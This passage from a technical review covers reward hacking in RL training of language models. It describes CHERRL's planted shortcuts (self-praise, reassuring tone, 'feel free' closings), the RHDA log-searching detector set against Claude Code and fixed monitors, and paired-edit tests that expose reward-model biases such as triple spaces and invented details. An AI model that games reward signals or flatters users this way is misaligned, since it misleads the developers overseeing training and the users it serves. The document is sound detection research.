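A language model applies the rubric normally to produce the clean score. A second copy of the same model checks only for the planted shortcut and sets *b* to 1 if the output contains it and 0 otherwise. The policy receives only the total, while the researchers record both parts.

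Wang and colleagues planted four shortcuts, one per run: certain words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or reassuring tone, and self-praise. They tried each on two task sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, making eight settings. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and used copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B as scorers.

They date the onset with two measures. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score at a given step. Since the difference is 0.5 for an output with the shortcut and 0 for one without, a gap of 0.10 means the second scorer found the shortcut in 20% of outputs. The other measure is the share of high-scoring outputs (proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. A program detects the shortcut by searching the text for fixed patterns, such as a closing from the "feel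 free" family, and reports a figure only when there are at least 20 high-scoring outputs.

The bonus makes the high-scoring group unrepresentative, because an output with the shortcut needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter it, while one without the shortcut needs an almost perfect clean score. Outputs with the shortcut can therefore make up a large share of this group while still being uncommon overall. The reward gap covers all outputs, so requiring both the share and the gap to be high helps avoid dating the onset too early.

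Wang and colleagues average each measure over five neighbouring steps, then look for the first step at which both the gap and the share reach a threshold. They use three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 combinations. A step with a gap of 0.09 and a share of 22%, for example, meets two of them. The onset is the most common result across the combinations, or the earliest of these if there is a tie, and the range runs from the earliest result to the latest.

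This makes the onset partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues present it as a reference for comparing detectors rather than an absolute truth, although their blind labelling of outputs suggested that people can agree on when a shortcut is visible. The rule also dates the spread of the shortcut regardless of whether the clean score is falling, and that spread could begin while the answers are still improving.

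### When the shortcuts spread

Six of the eight settings produced reward hacking, in which the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never adopted the rewarded feature, which was a warm tone on VerInstruct and a three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy wrote these too rarely on those tasks for a bonus to have much effect.

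The table lists the six other settings by onset. The odds ratio in the last column compares how often the shortcut appeared in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding the shortcut in a good output were half the odds of finding it in a bad one.

| Task | Planted shortcut | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
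| HealthBench | "Feel free" closing | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

On both tasks, the shortcuts with higher ratios spread earlier. This is probably because training reinforces whatever good outputs contain, so a shortcut that often appears in good outputs spreads with them until the bonus becomes the main cause of its spread. Self-praise appeared more often in bad outputs, so the bonus had to outweigh those outputs' low clean scores. But this explanation is based on six runs, and both of the very late ones involved self-praise, so something else about self-praise could have caused the delay.

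Larger bonuses made some shortcuts spread sooner. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the "feel free" closing reached a fifth of high-scoring answers at steps 139, 93 and 80. The three-part format took about 170 steps to reach the same share at every bonus size, and about another 140 to reach 30%. It was the only one of the six shortcuts that did not spread quickly after its onset. When the researchers asked the untrained policy directly for each shortcut, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. A small model may be slow to exploit a shortcut because it has trouble producing it.

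The hacking reduced the benefit of training. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training without a planted shortcut raised the score to 33.3, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3 for the three hacked policies. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a planted shortcut scored 47.4, and those trained with one scored between 36.1 and 44.4.

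A general test could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored higher (10.5) than the policy from the clean run (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test is also biased toward some of the hacked styles.

### An agent that searches the training logs

Wang and colleagues used the six runs to test RHDA, their Reward Hacking Detection Agent. RHDA is a language model with tools for searching a training log. Each log entry contains the step, prompt, output, rubric and proxy reward, which is rescaled to a common range. The log leaves out the clean score, the bonus and everything else that would identify the shortcut.

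RHDA can read outputs from any step, check for common signs of reward hacking, write and run Python programs, and keep a record of its hypotheses. It is meant to report the step at which hacking began, the evidence, and why it chose that step, or to give no alert if none of its hypotheses survives checking.

In the run with the "feel free" closings, RHDA first sampled early, middle and late outputs and found that the late ones often ended in the same way. It then counted the phrase at a series of steps to find where it became common, and searched that part of the run more closely. It dated the onset to step 91, the same step as the reference. In another run, it used a similar method to find that "empower" and related words had become common in high-scoring outputs, and dated the change to step 115, one step before the reference.

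The evidence for a start date is that the shortcut is rare before it, becomes more common around it, and stays common afterwards. In an earlier trial with a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps of the "empower" run, so it lacked evidence of the rise. It correctly recognised the hacking but dated its onset to the final step, 631, more than 500 steps too late.

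The main test compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with fixed monitors. Claude Code received the same logs and instructions to look for reward hacking, and could write its own programs. The fixed monitors received three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning. They judged each step separately and had no tools. One version also received the proxy reward.

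The table shows each detector's total distance from the reference onset over the six runs. The next column counts only the steps by which the detector fell outside the reference range.

| Detector and model | Total error (steps) | Error outside the ranges | Runs missed | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | 1.67 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | Not reported |
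| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Fixed monitor with rewards | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 | 0.10 |

The two rows with Qwen3.5-plus give the cleanest comparison between RHDA and a coding agent, because both use the same model and differ only in tools and procedure. A stronger model therefore does not explain why RHDA had the smaller error and used fewer tokens.

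With only six runs, a single run can change the totals a lot. The three-part format accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of error for RHDA's best version, even though its answer there was within the wide reference range. The same run accounts for 180 of the 274 steps for Claude Code with Opus, which raised the alarm at step 121 instead of 301. Without that run, the totals are 38 for RHDA, 94 for Opus and 133 for Sonnet. RHDA still has the lowest total, but Opus moves ahead of both Sonnet and Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus.

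### How far the comparison can be trusted

The fixed monitors were given only 48 outputs from a whole run, three from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, while RHDA had no limit on tool calls and used about 17 times as many tokens. When a shortcut occurs in 20% of outputs, a sample of three has only a 49% chance of containing it. In a run of 631 steps, the sampled steps are also about 42 steps apart, so even a perfect monitor could easily date the start of a shortcut dozens of steps late.

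RHDA generally did better with more searching, but not steadily. When Wang and colleagues limited it to very few tool calls, it dated the start of self-praise on VerInstruct and of the reassuring tone on HealthBench to near the end of the run, and it mostly gave no alert for the three-part format. In the "feel free" run, some medium limits produced dates that were too early, possibly because ordinary changes in style resembled the shortcut.

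Small samples probably don't explain all of the monitors' failures. The three runs they missed were the three on HealthBench, and two of those shortcuts began before step 100. In those two runs, most of the 16 sampled steps would have come after the shortcut had spread, so the monitors must have read many answers that contained it. More likely, a doctor-like answer with a warm ending looked normal to the monitors, because they judged each step separately and could not see that earlier answers had ended differently. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give a monitor the same 48 outputs at once or many more outputs per step.

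The monitors' dates also varied widely when the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs. The standard deviation of their answers was about 160 steps without the reward and 120 with it (variances of about 27,000 and 14,000), compared with about 8 steps for RHDA (a variance of 62). The monitors' totals of 217 and 300 are therefore too noisy to show that seeing the reward made the dates worse, but they show no clear benefit from it.

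A detector can give nearly the same date each time a test is repeated and still be wrong. Claude Code with Opus had the lowest variance of all, 43, even though the four runs included the one in which it was 180 steps early. A detector's confidence doesn't prove that the date is right either, as Wang and colleagues point out, because an agent that has looked only at the beginning and end of a run can also be confident.

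All six runs contained reward hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The two settings in which the policy ignored the planted shortcut could have been used to test for false alarms, as could the clean runs. Such a test matters because style changes for many harmless reasons in ordinary training, and a detector that always finds something would be of little use. The earlier trial with Qwen3-235B-A22B also used one of the six runs, so RHDA's developers had some experience with at least part of the test.

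Another limitation is that RHDA searched complete logs after training had ended, so it could work backwards from late outputs in which the shortcut was obvious. A developer deciding whether to stop a run has only the outputs up to the current step. Knowing that hacking began at step 91 helps the developer choose which saved version of the policy to restore, but the test does not show that RHDA would have detected the hacking at step 91, or even at step 120.

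RHDA is cheap, however. Searching a whole run took about 1.7 million tokens and cost the researchers about five cents. AMARIS uses more tokens than that on the individual reports for a single step. RHDA avoids most of this token use by reading only a small sample to form a hypothesis, then having a program count the suspected phrase in the rest of the log. This works well for shortcuts that leave a fixed trace in the text. Flattery and needless refusals are harder for a program to count, so an analyst would still have to read those outputs.

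### The right date with the wrong cause

The test scores only the onset date. Wang and colleagues also list the cause each detector named, and some detectors dated the onset well but named the wrong cause.

| Planted shortcut | Detector | Error in steps | Cause it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, HealthBench | RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 1 early | A formatting template |
| "Feel free" closing, HealthBench | RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 5 early | Longer answers, with the closing as evidence |
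| Reassuring tone, HealthBench | RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 7 late | Padding with comments about the answer |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 12 late | Exploiting a structured format |
| Reassuring tone, HealthBench | Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | Added conversational closings |
| "Empower" words, VerInstruct | Claude Code, Sonnet | 102 late | Longer answers built around "empower" |

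Claude Code with Sonnet named something close to the planted shortcut in all six runs, although its total dating error was more than twice that of RHDA's best version. A developer who only wants to know what to repair might prefer Sonnet's answers. Wang and colleagues did not score the causes that the tools named, and some are debatable. For example, RHDA's label for the "feel free" run was wrong, but the evidence it gave pointed to the right phrase.

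Misdiagnosing the cause can lead to a useless fix. If the developer of the "feel free" run thought the policy was being rewarded for length, they might add a penalty for long answers. The policy could then shorten everything except the closing, which would still earn its 0.5 bonus.

Such mistakes are easy to make because several features of the text tend to change together. An added closing makes an answer longer, and a paragraph of self-praise at the end can look like part of a template. These features all become more common at about the same step and correlate with higher rewards, so a detector can find the right step and still have several plausible causes to choose from. In CHERRL, the researchers know which feature earns the bonus because they planted it. In an ordinary run, a developer would have to change one feature at a time and see whether the score changes.

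## Tracing a behaviour to a shortcut in the reward model

A paired edit involves changing one feature of an output, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the scores of the two versions. In the "feel free" run, deleting the closing would have removed the whole 0.5 bonus, while deleting a sentence of the same length from the middle of the answer would have kept it, ruling out length as the cause.

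Comparing existing outputs with and without the feature is easier than making paired edits, but it gives weaker evidence because the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, polite answers might score higher only because the policy tends to be polite when it answers correctly. A paired edit avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same answer.

### Five edited answers

In this invented example, an analyst reports that the policy often begins its replies by praising the user. The developer takes five replies without praise, adds the sentence "You've clearly put a lot of thought into this" to each, and scores both versions with the reward model.

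| The user asked for | Without praise | With praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of a household budget | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 |
| Help with a tax form | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Comments on their own poem | 1.7 | 3.1 | +1.4 |
| A correction to a spreadsheet formula | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| A week of meals | 2.6 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| Mean | 2.76 | 3.36 | +0.60 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.6 means a 65% chance that a judge would prefer the version with praise. The effect of praise on training depends on how widely scores vary among answers to the same prompt. If their standard deviation is 0.5, praise raises the score by more than one standard deviation and GRPO will reinforce it strongly, whereas praise will have little effect if the standard deviation is 5.

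The original replies score anywhere from 1.7 to 4.0, so a comparison of praised and unpraised replies to different prompts could easily have missed an effect of 0.6. Pairing removes that variation, but five pairs are still too few. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.09 to 1.29, which includes zero, and the mean falls to 0.40 without the poem. Twenty pairs with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.34 and 0.86. The developer should also try more prompts in which users share their own work, since praise may raise the score most there.

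### What else could explain the difference

The added sentence also makes every reply longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they are helpful. To test whether length raised the score, the developer can instead add a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Here are some comments on what you have sent me." If that raises the score by 0.5, praise accounts for only 0.1 of the original 0.6 increase.

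A language model editing an answer may change more than the developer asked for, and the risk is greater if it writes two new answers instead. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test of whether a reward model favours the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote answers with and without the word to 1,000 prompts. Those with it scored 5.84 on average, against 5.23 for the others, and won 76.9% of the pairs. The paired answers had similar content, but they could also have differed in tone or detail. Four other reward models gave the answers with "AI" lower average scores than those without, which makes it less likely that the answers with "AI" were better.

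Edits can also make a text sound odd, for instance if an answer begins with "Second" because the editor deleted the first point. It helps to test in both directions, adding the feature to some answers and removing it from others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if it passes an edit test in both directions and the reward model's preference differs from a human preference.

The human preference matters because the edit may have improved the answer, in which case a higher score is not a fault. For example, encouragement may be useful to someone who has just written a first poem. The developer therefore needs a person, or a judge more trustworthy than the reward model, to compare the two versions without seeing their scores.

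### Suspicious patterns in preference data

The preference data used to train a reward model is a natural place to look for features to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each suspected pattern as a short program, such as one that counts list items. The method runs these programs on one part of a dataset to find patterns associated with a particular label, then keeps those whose association also holds in another part.

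They applied this method to RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark for testing reward models. In its safety questions, the strongest pattern was refusal wording. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so practically every answer containing one had the same label. In other parts of the benchmark, the labels correlated with length, markdown headers or a teacherly opening in maths answers. In the precise instruction-following part, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

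These are only correlations, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on this data. A refusal is often the right answer to a safety question, and an apology may simply come with it. To find out whether a reward model scores an answer higher for the apology, a developer would have to delete "I'm sorry", keep the refusal, and score the answer again.

Their experiments with text classifiers, where they did edit the text, show why this step is necessary. In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" predicted the rating well, with odds ratios averaging about 5. But when GPT-4o removed these words while preserving the opinion, the predictions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, hardly changed. None of the 13 patterns they tested had a significant effect. BERT had probably learned to recognise the opinion from the rest of the review.

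The result was different for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of ten suspected patterns, including the number of words the sentences shared. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. A developer therefore has to test the reward model in use, because they can't tell from the data alone which shortcuts it learned. For the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, the test did not detect an effect in either model, but it used only 27 edited examples and could have missed a real one.

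### A language model that proposes the biases

An analyst's report gives the developer one suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for suspects before any policy has trained on the reward. They examined Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. For a feature A, they measure two things on edited pairs:

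R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

A feature A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that it raises the reward but the judge rates the answer as worse with it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people.

The search starts from 20 topics, such as Python debugging or the assistant's opinion of politicians. One language model writes prompts on each topic, and six open-weight models answer them. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes features that might explain the order. The researchers do not tell this model that they are looking for biases, because it might then list only the known ones. They also reverse the scores, so the model looks for features of apparently bad answers that scored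 highly.

Another model edits each feature into a sample of answers. The search keeps the features that best combine high R with low J, gets four variations of each, and tests again, for five rounds in all. The strangest result came from a typing error in one of the sampled answers about politics.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge's win rate for the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
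| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, but variations on them led to one that raised it, triple spaces. Triple spaces leave every word unchanged, so better content can't explain the higher score. But they may add tokens, so a preference for length could still contribute. The bias also appeared on most of the other topics that called for conversational plain text.

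After a check on new prompts and a manual review, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. They included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search, and claiming to learn continuously from conversations. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had significant effects on both the reward and the judge's preference. Three different models made the edits, the effect had to be significant with at least two of them, and the significance threshold was adjusted for the number of candidates. Because this test was strict, the other seven may include real but weaker biases.

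The proposed description can be too narrow. For questions about invented events, the search suggested that the reward model might favour a short, uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers then wrote a broader description by hand, which covered specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the edited answers in only about 16% of pairs. A developer who penalised only invented quotations would have left most of this bias in place.

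The published pairs also show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. In one, the original answer is a single sentence saying the model can't provide information about newspaper articles. The edit adds an invented denial by an editor, which makes the answer about two thirds longer. In another, the original is only "I can't fulfill that request", and the edit adds advice about how people who sneak into concerts get caught, which changes the length and turns a refusal into partial help. For the broader test of false details, the researchers told the editing models to keep the length about the same and not to change whether the answer refused. GPT-5 mini rated most edited pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature, but it is also one of the three editing models.

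A reward model's biases can depend on the topic. Across a broad mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the reward, but for how-to questions, lists raised it too. A developer should therefore run the edit test on the kind of prompt where the analyst noticed the behaviour.

The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases, the language model proposed the right feature most reliably if some of the sampled answers had it and others did not, because it had nothing to compare when the feature appeared in every answer or in none. The main results cover only one family of reward models, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong ones and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found that scores depended on the order of answers and on the style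 of particular models.

### Is it the scorer or the rubric?

When the reward comes from a rubric, a paired edit can show that a feature raises the reward without showing whether the scorer or the rubric is at fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a second set of judges to distinguish the two cases.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, scored the answers in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a strong one, scored them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers, but its scores were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from how the judges applied the rubrics.

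Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which an answer now earned credit but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Scorer | Medical questions | Science questions |
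|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the credit the policy had newly gained from the weak scorer was therefore undeserved. The exploitation rate can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because genuine improvements run out, and the two causes can't be told apart from the rate alone. But the policy did get worse on an outside test, HealthBench, where its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong scorer, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate on medical questions rose about as much when larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with the weak scorer.

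The researchers also had a language model diagnose the individual errors. GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the scorer's reason for giving credit and the panel's reasons for refusing it, then described in one sentence what the scorer had failed to enforce. The 53,447 cases fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by recommending a test without saying when to have it.
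- In 34.6%, the scorer gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic but not the specific point.

The weak scorer made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria and requiring explicit statements might therefore help with either scorer, though the study did not test these changes.

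The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails and is scored out of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong scorer, scored about 80 in both fields. By this measure it agreed with experts as well as the panel did, so some of the "errors" in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so its larger gap is easier to believe.

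### When a correct score still rewards a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric by having the panel's three models compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. In the medical run with the strong scorer, the models preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred those from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric was therefore rewarding something that the same models otherwise considered worse.

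On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had nearly tripled from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the second kind.

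Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. But the study did not retrain a policy with more weight on avoiding errors, so it does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline. The judges without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, which may also have favoured the untrained model. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

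A better scorer reduced the damage but did not remove it. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak scorer and 0.95 with the strong one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on scoring errors, also concludes that a better verifier can't fix a badly specified rubric.

A developer could apply the same comparison to a single paired edit. Suppose that adding a list of general health tips to an answer raises the training score:

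| Strong judges with the rubric | Strong judges without the rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Do not raise the score | Prefer the original | The scorer misapplies the rubric |
| Raise the score | Prefer the original | The rubric pays for the tips |
| Raise the score | Prefer the edited answer | The tips improve the answer |

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training has stopped helping without asking any judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measure how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

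gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. In all four main runs, it followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak scorer, the training reward was still at or near its highest when the run ended, long after the panel's scores had peaked. The gap can therefore help show when to stop training, but it can't identify the shortcut. These results come from one training run per setting.

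### Paired edits as an alarm

Developers can also make paired edits routinely during training. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) make ten edited versions of each output. Five change only the format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keep the length within 5% of the original. The other five keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. Automatic checks reject edits that change the meaning too much, and people judged 87% of a sample to be equivalent to the originals.

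For each kind of edit, the researchers subtract the average score of the edited versions from the original score. They then calculate how much of the total drop comes from format:

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G suggests that the output's score came from its layout. They give two examples that the judge scored almost the same.

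| Output | Judge's score | Human score | Format drop | Content drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text with many bullets and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

For the concise summary, G is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. For the repetitive text it is 0.31 / 0.19, or about 1.6, although the researchers say that G lies between 0 and 1. G falls outside that range when paraphrases score higher than the original, as they did here. The content edits are also hard to interpret. A faithful paraphrase should be as good as the original, so a drop in its score may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than content.

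The full detector combines G with two other signals: whether the judge's scores are drifting away from human scores, and whether the reasoning behind correct answers is getting worse. Akter and colleagues tested it on 1,200 human-labelled outputs covering summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations, and report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. About 17% of the outputs, or roughly 205, were gaming the judge. With that precision and recall, the detector would catch about 161 of them and raise about 56 false alarms.

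The two headline figures match those for summarisation with GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The simple average across all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. The paired edits improved the detector slightly. Without them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.694. A detector that used only length scored 0.534.

In runs of ten checkpoints, the detector gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, which is enough time to pause a run and read some outputs. However, the paper describes this early warning mainly in terms of another signal, the weakening correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over a run, and the alarm came at the fourth checkpoint. The result is therefore weak evidence that paired edits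 alone would warn as early.

### Which shortcut a policy finds first

Researchers deliberately trained a model to please reward models for an auditing game. In ordinary training, however, the two CHERRL settings without hacking suggest that a reward model's bias matters only if the policy produces the relevant feature often enough. For example, none of the sampled answers about politics contained triple spaces until an editing model added them.

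In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which shortcut a policy would exploit first. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced each of a set of worthless answers, such as a lone bracket, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often the policy would receive an undeserved reward for that answer. In every main run where the policy exploited the judge, the answer with the highest product was the first to spread. Ranking the answers by the judge's error rate alone gave the correct prediction in only half of those runs.

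These were small models solving maths problems, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the policy to produce the worthless answers because these were otherwise too rare to spread. The policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. The prediction covers only the first shortcut, and in some runs a second one, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it.

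## How reliable the diagnoses are compared with human review

An analyst can miss a fault, blame the wrong cause, quote evidence that isn't in the output, or give a different answer when it reads the same output again. Given the cetirizine refusal, for example, one analyst might call the answer normal. Another might notice the refusal but blame the policy's small size instead of the safety criterion that caused it. A third might blame the right criterion but quote a sentence that isn't in the output.

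Most of the evidence is about detection. Several studies compare models with people at judging whether an output is sycophantic or a hack, and a few test whether models name the right cause or give the same answer when asked again. Quotations from the output would be the easiest part of a diagnosis to check, but published results mostly cover the verdicts.

### Benchmark gains and diagnostic accuracy

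AMARIS provides little direct evidence about its analyst's accuracy. Wu and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores for policies trained with the system. These policies beat the strongest alternative by 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 2.2 points on IFBench. They say they audited the rubrics through ablations (removing parts of the system to see what changes), an analysis of how the rubrics evolved, and case studies. None of these compares the analyst's reports with a person's reading of the same rollouts.

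A policy can improve even if many of the diagnoses are wrong. An analyst that reported padding in every output would often be wrong, but its reports might still lead to a useful criterion against padding. Accurate reports could also lead to a badly worded criterion that makes the policy worse.

Wu and colleagues also tried three models as scorer and analyst. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest, Qwen3-30B, gave the worst result when all prompts shared a rubric (40.8, against 41.1 and 41.4) and the best when each prompt had its own (41.9, against 41.6 and 41.1). Either the three models diagnose about equally well or differences in their diagnoses barely affect the benchmark score. The researchers changed the scorer and analyst together, so even a clear difference would not have shown which role mattered.

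### Recognising a shortcut that someone has described

Wang and colleagues had five of their paper's authors independently label 120 outputs from four of the six hacked CHERRL runs. In each run, ten outputs came from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it. The readers saw the prompt, the output and a definition of the planted shortcut, but not the training step, the reward or any detector's answer. They marked the shortcut in each output as absent, weak or dominant.

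All five chose the same label for 85 of the outputs, and at least four did for 101. In 34 of the 35 cases without full agreement, the labels differed by only one level. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.897.

This agreement is high, but the readers knew what to look for, had practised on labelled examples and belonged to the team that ran the experiment. Someone who knows that a run rewards the word "empower" will easily find it. An analyst reviewing an ordinary training run has no such definition, so the audit shows how well people recognise a known shortcut and gives little evidence of how well they would discover an unknown one. It also left out the runs with the "feel free" closing and the reassuring tone, two of the three that the fixed monitors missed. People might agree less about these shortcuts because they look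 like ordinary politeness.

A second check tested the clean score, which CHERRL uses as its measure of quality. Two authors divided up the outputs from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps and scored them with the judge's own rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports using the clean score to follow broad trends. But the average leaves out the direction of each difference, so it can't show whether the judge was consistently too generous. It also doesn't show how much two people would have differed on the same output.

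### Models and people judging sycophancy

Researchers who build sycophancy benchmarks often compare their model judge with human readers before relying on it. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people read each of 300 replies and decided whether it suggested the user had done something wrong. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people read each of 90 replies and decided whether it broke a particular rule. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with human labels on 100 examples each from debates, ethical questions and questions with a false premise. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, checked its sycophancy judge on 50 examples.

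The table gives percentage agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets where available. Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is needed because two readers who call nearly everything normal will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise sycophancy.

| Study | Judgement | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the reply break the given rule? | 88.9% (0.76) | 86.7% (0.71) |
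| *Interaction Context* | Does the reply suggest the user was wrong? | 75.2% | 81.5% (0.63) |
| *Measuring Sycophancy* | Debates | – | 98.4% (0.92) |
| *Measuring Sycophancy* | Ethical questions | – | 86.4% (0.69) |
| *Measuring Sycophancy* | False premises | – | 81.0% (0.63) |
| *PersistBench* | Is the reply a sycophantic failure? | – | 78.0% (0.54) |

*EUDAIMONIA* gives the fairest comparison. In that study, the model agreed with individual people almost as often as they agreed with each other. *Interaction Context* compares the model with the majority of three readers, which smooths out individual slips, but compares the readers with each other one at a time. This difference favors the model, which seems to do better than people in that study.

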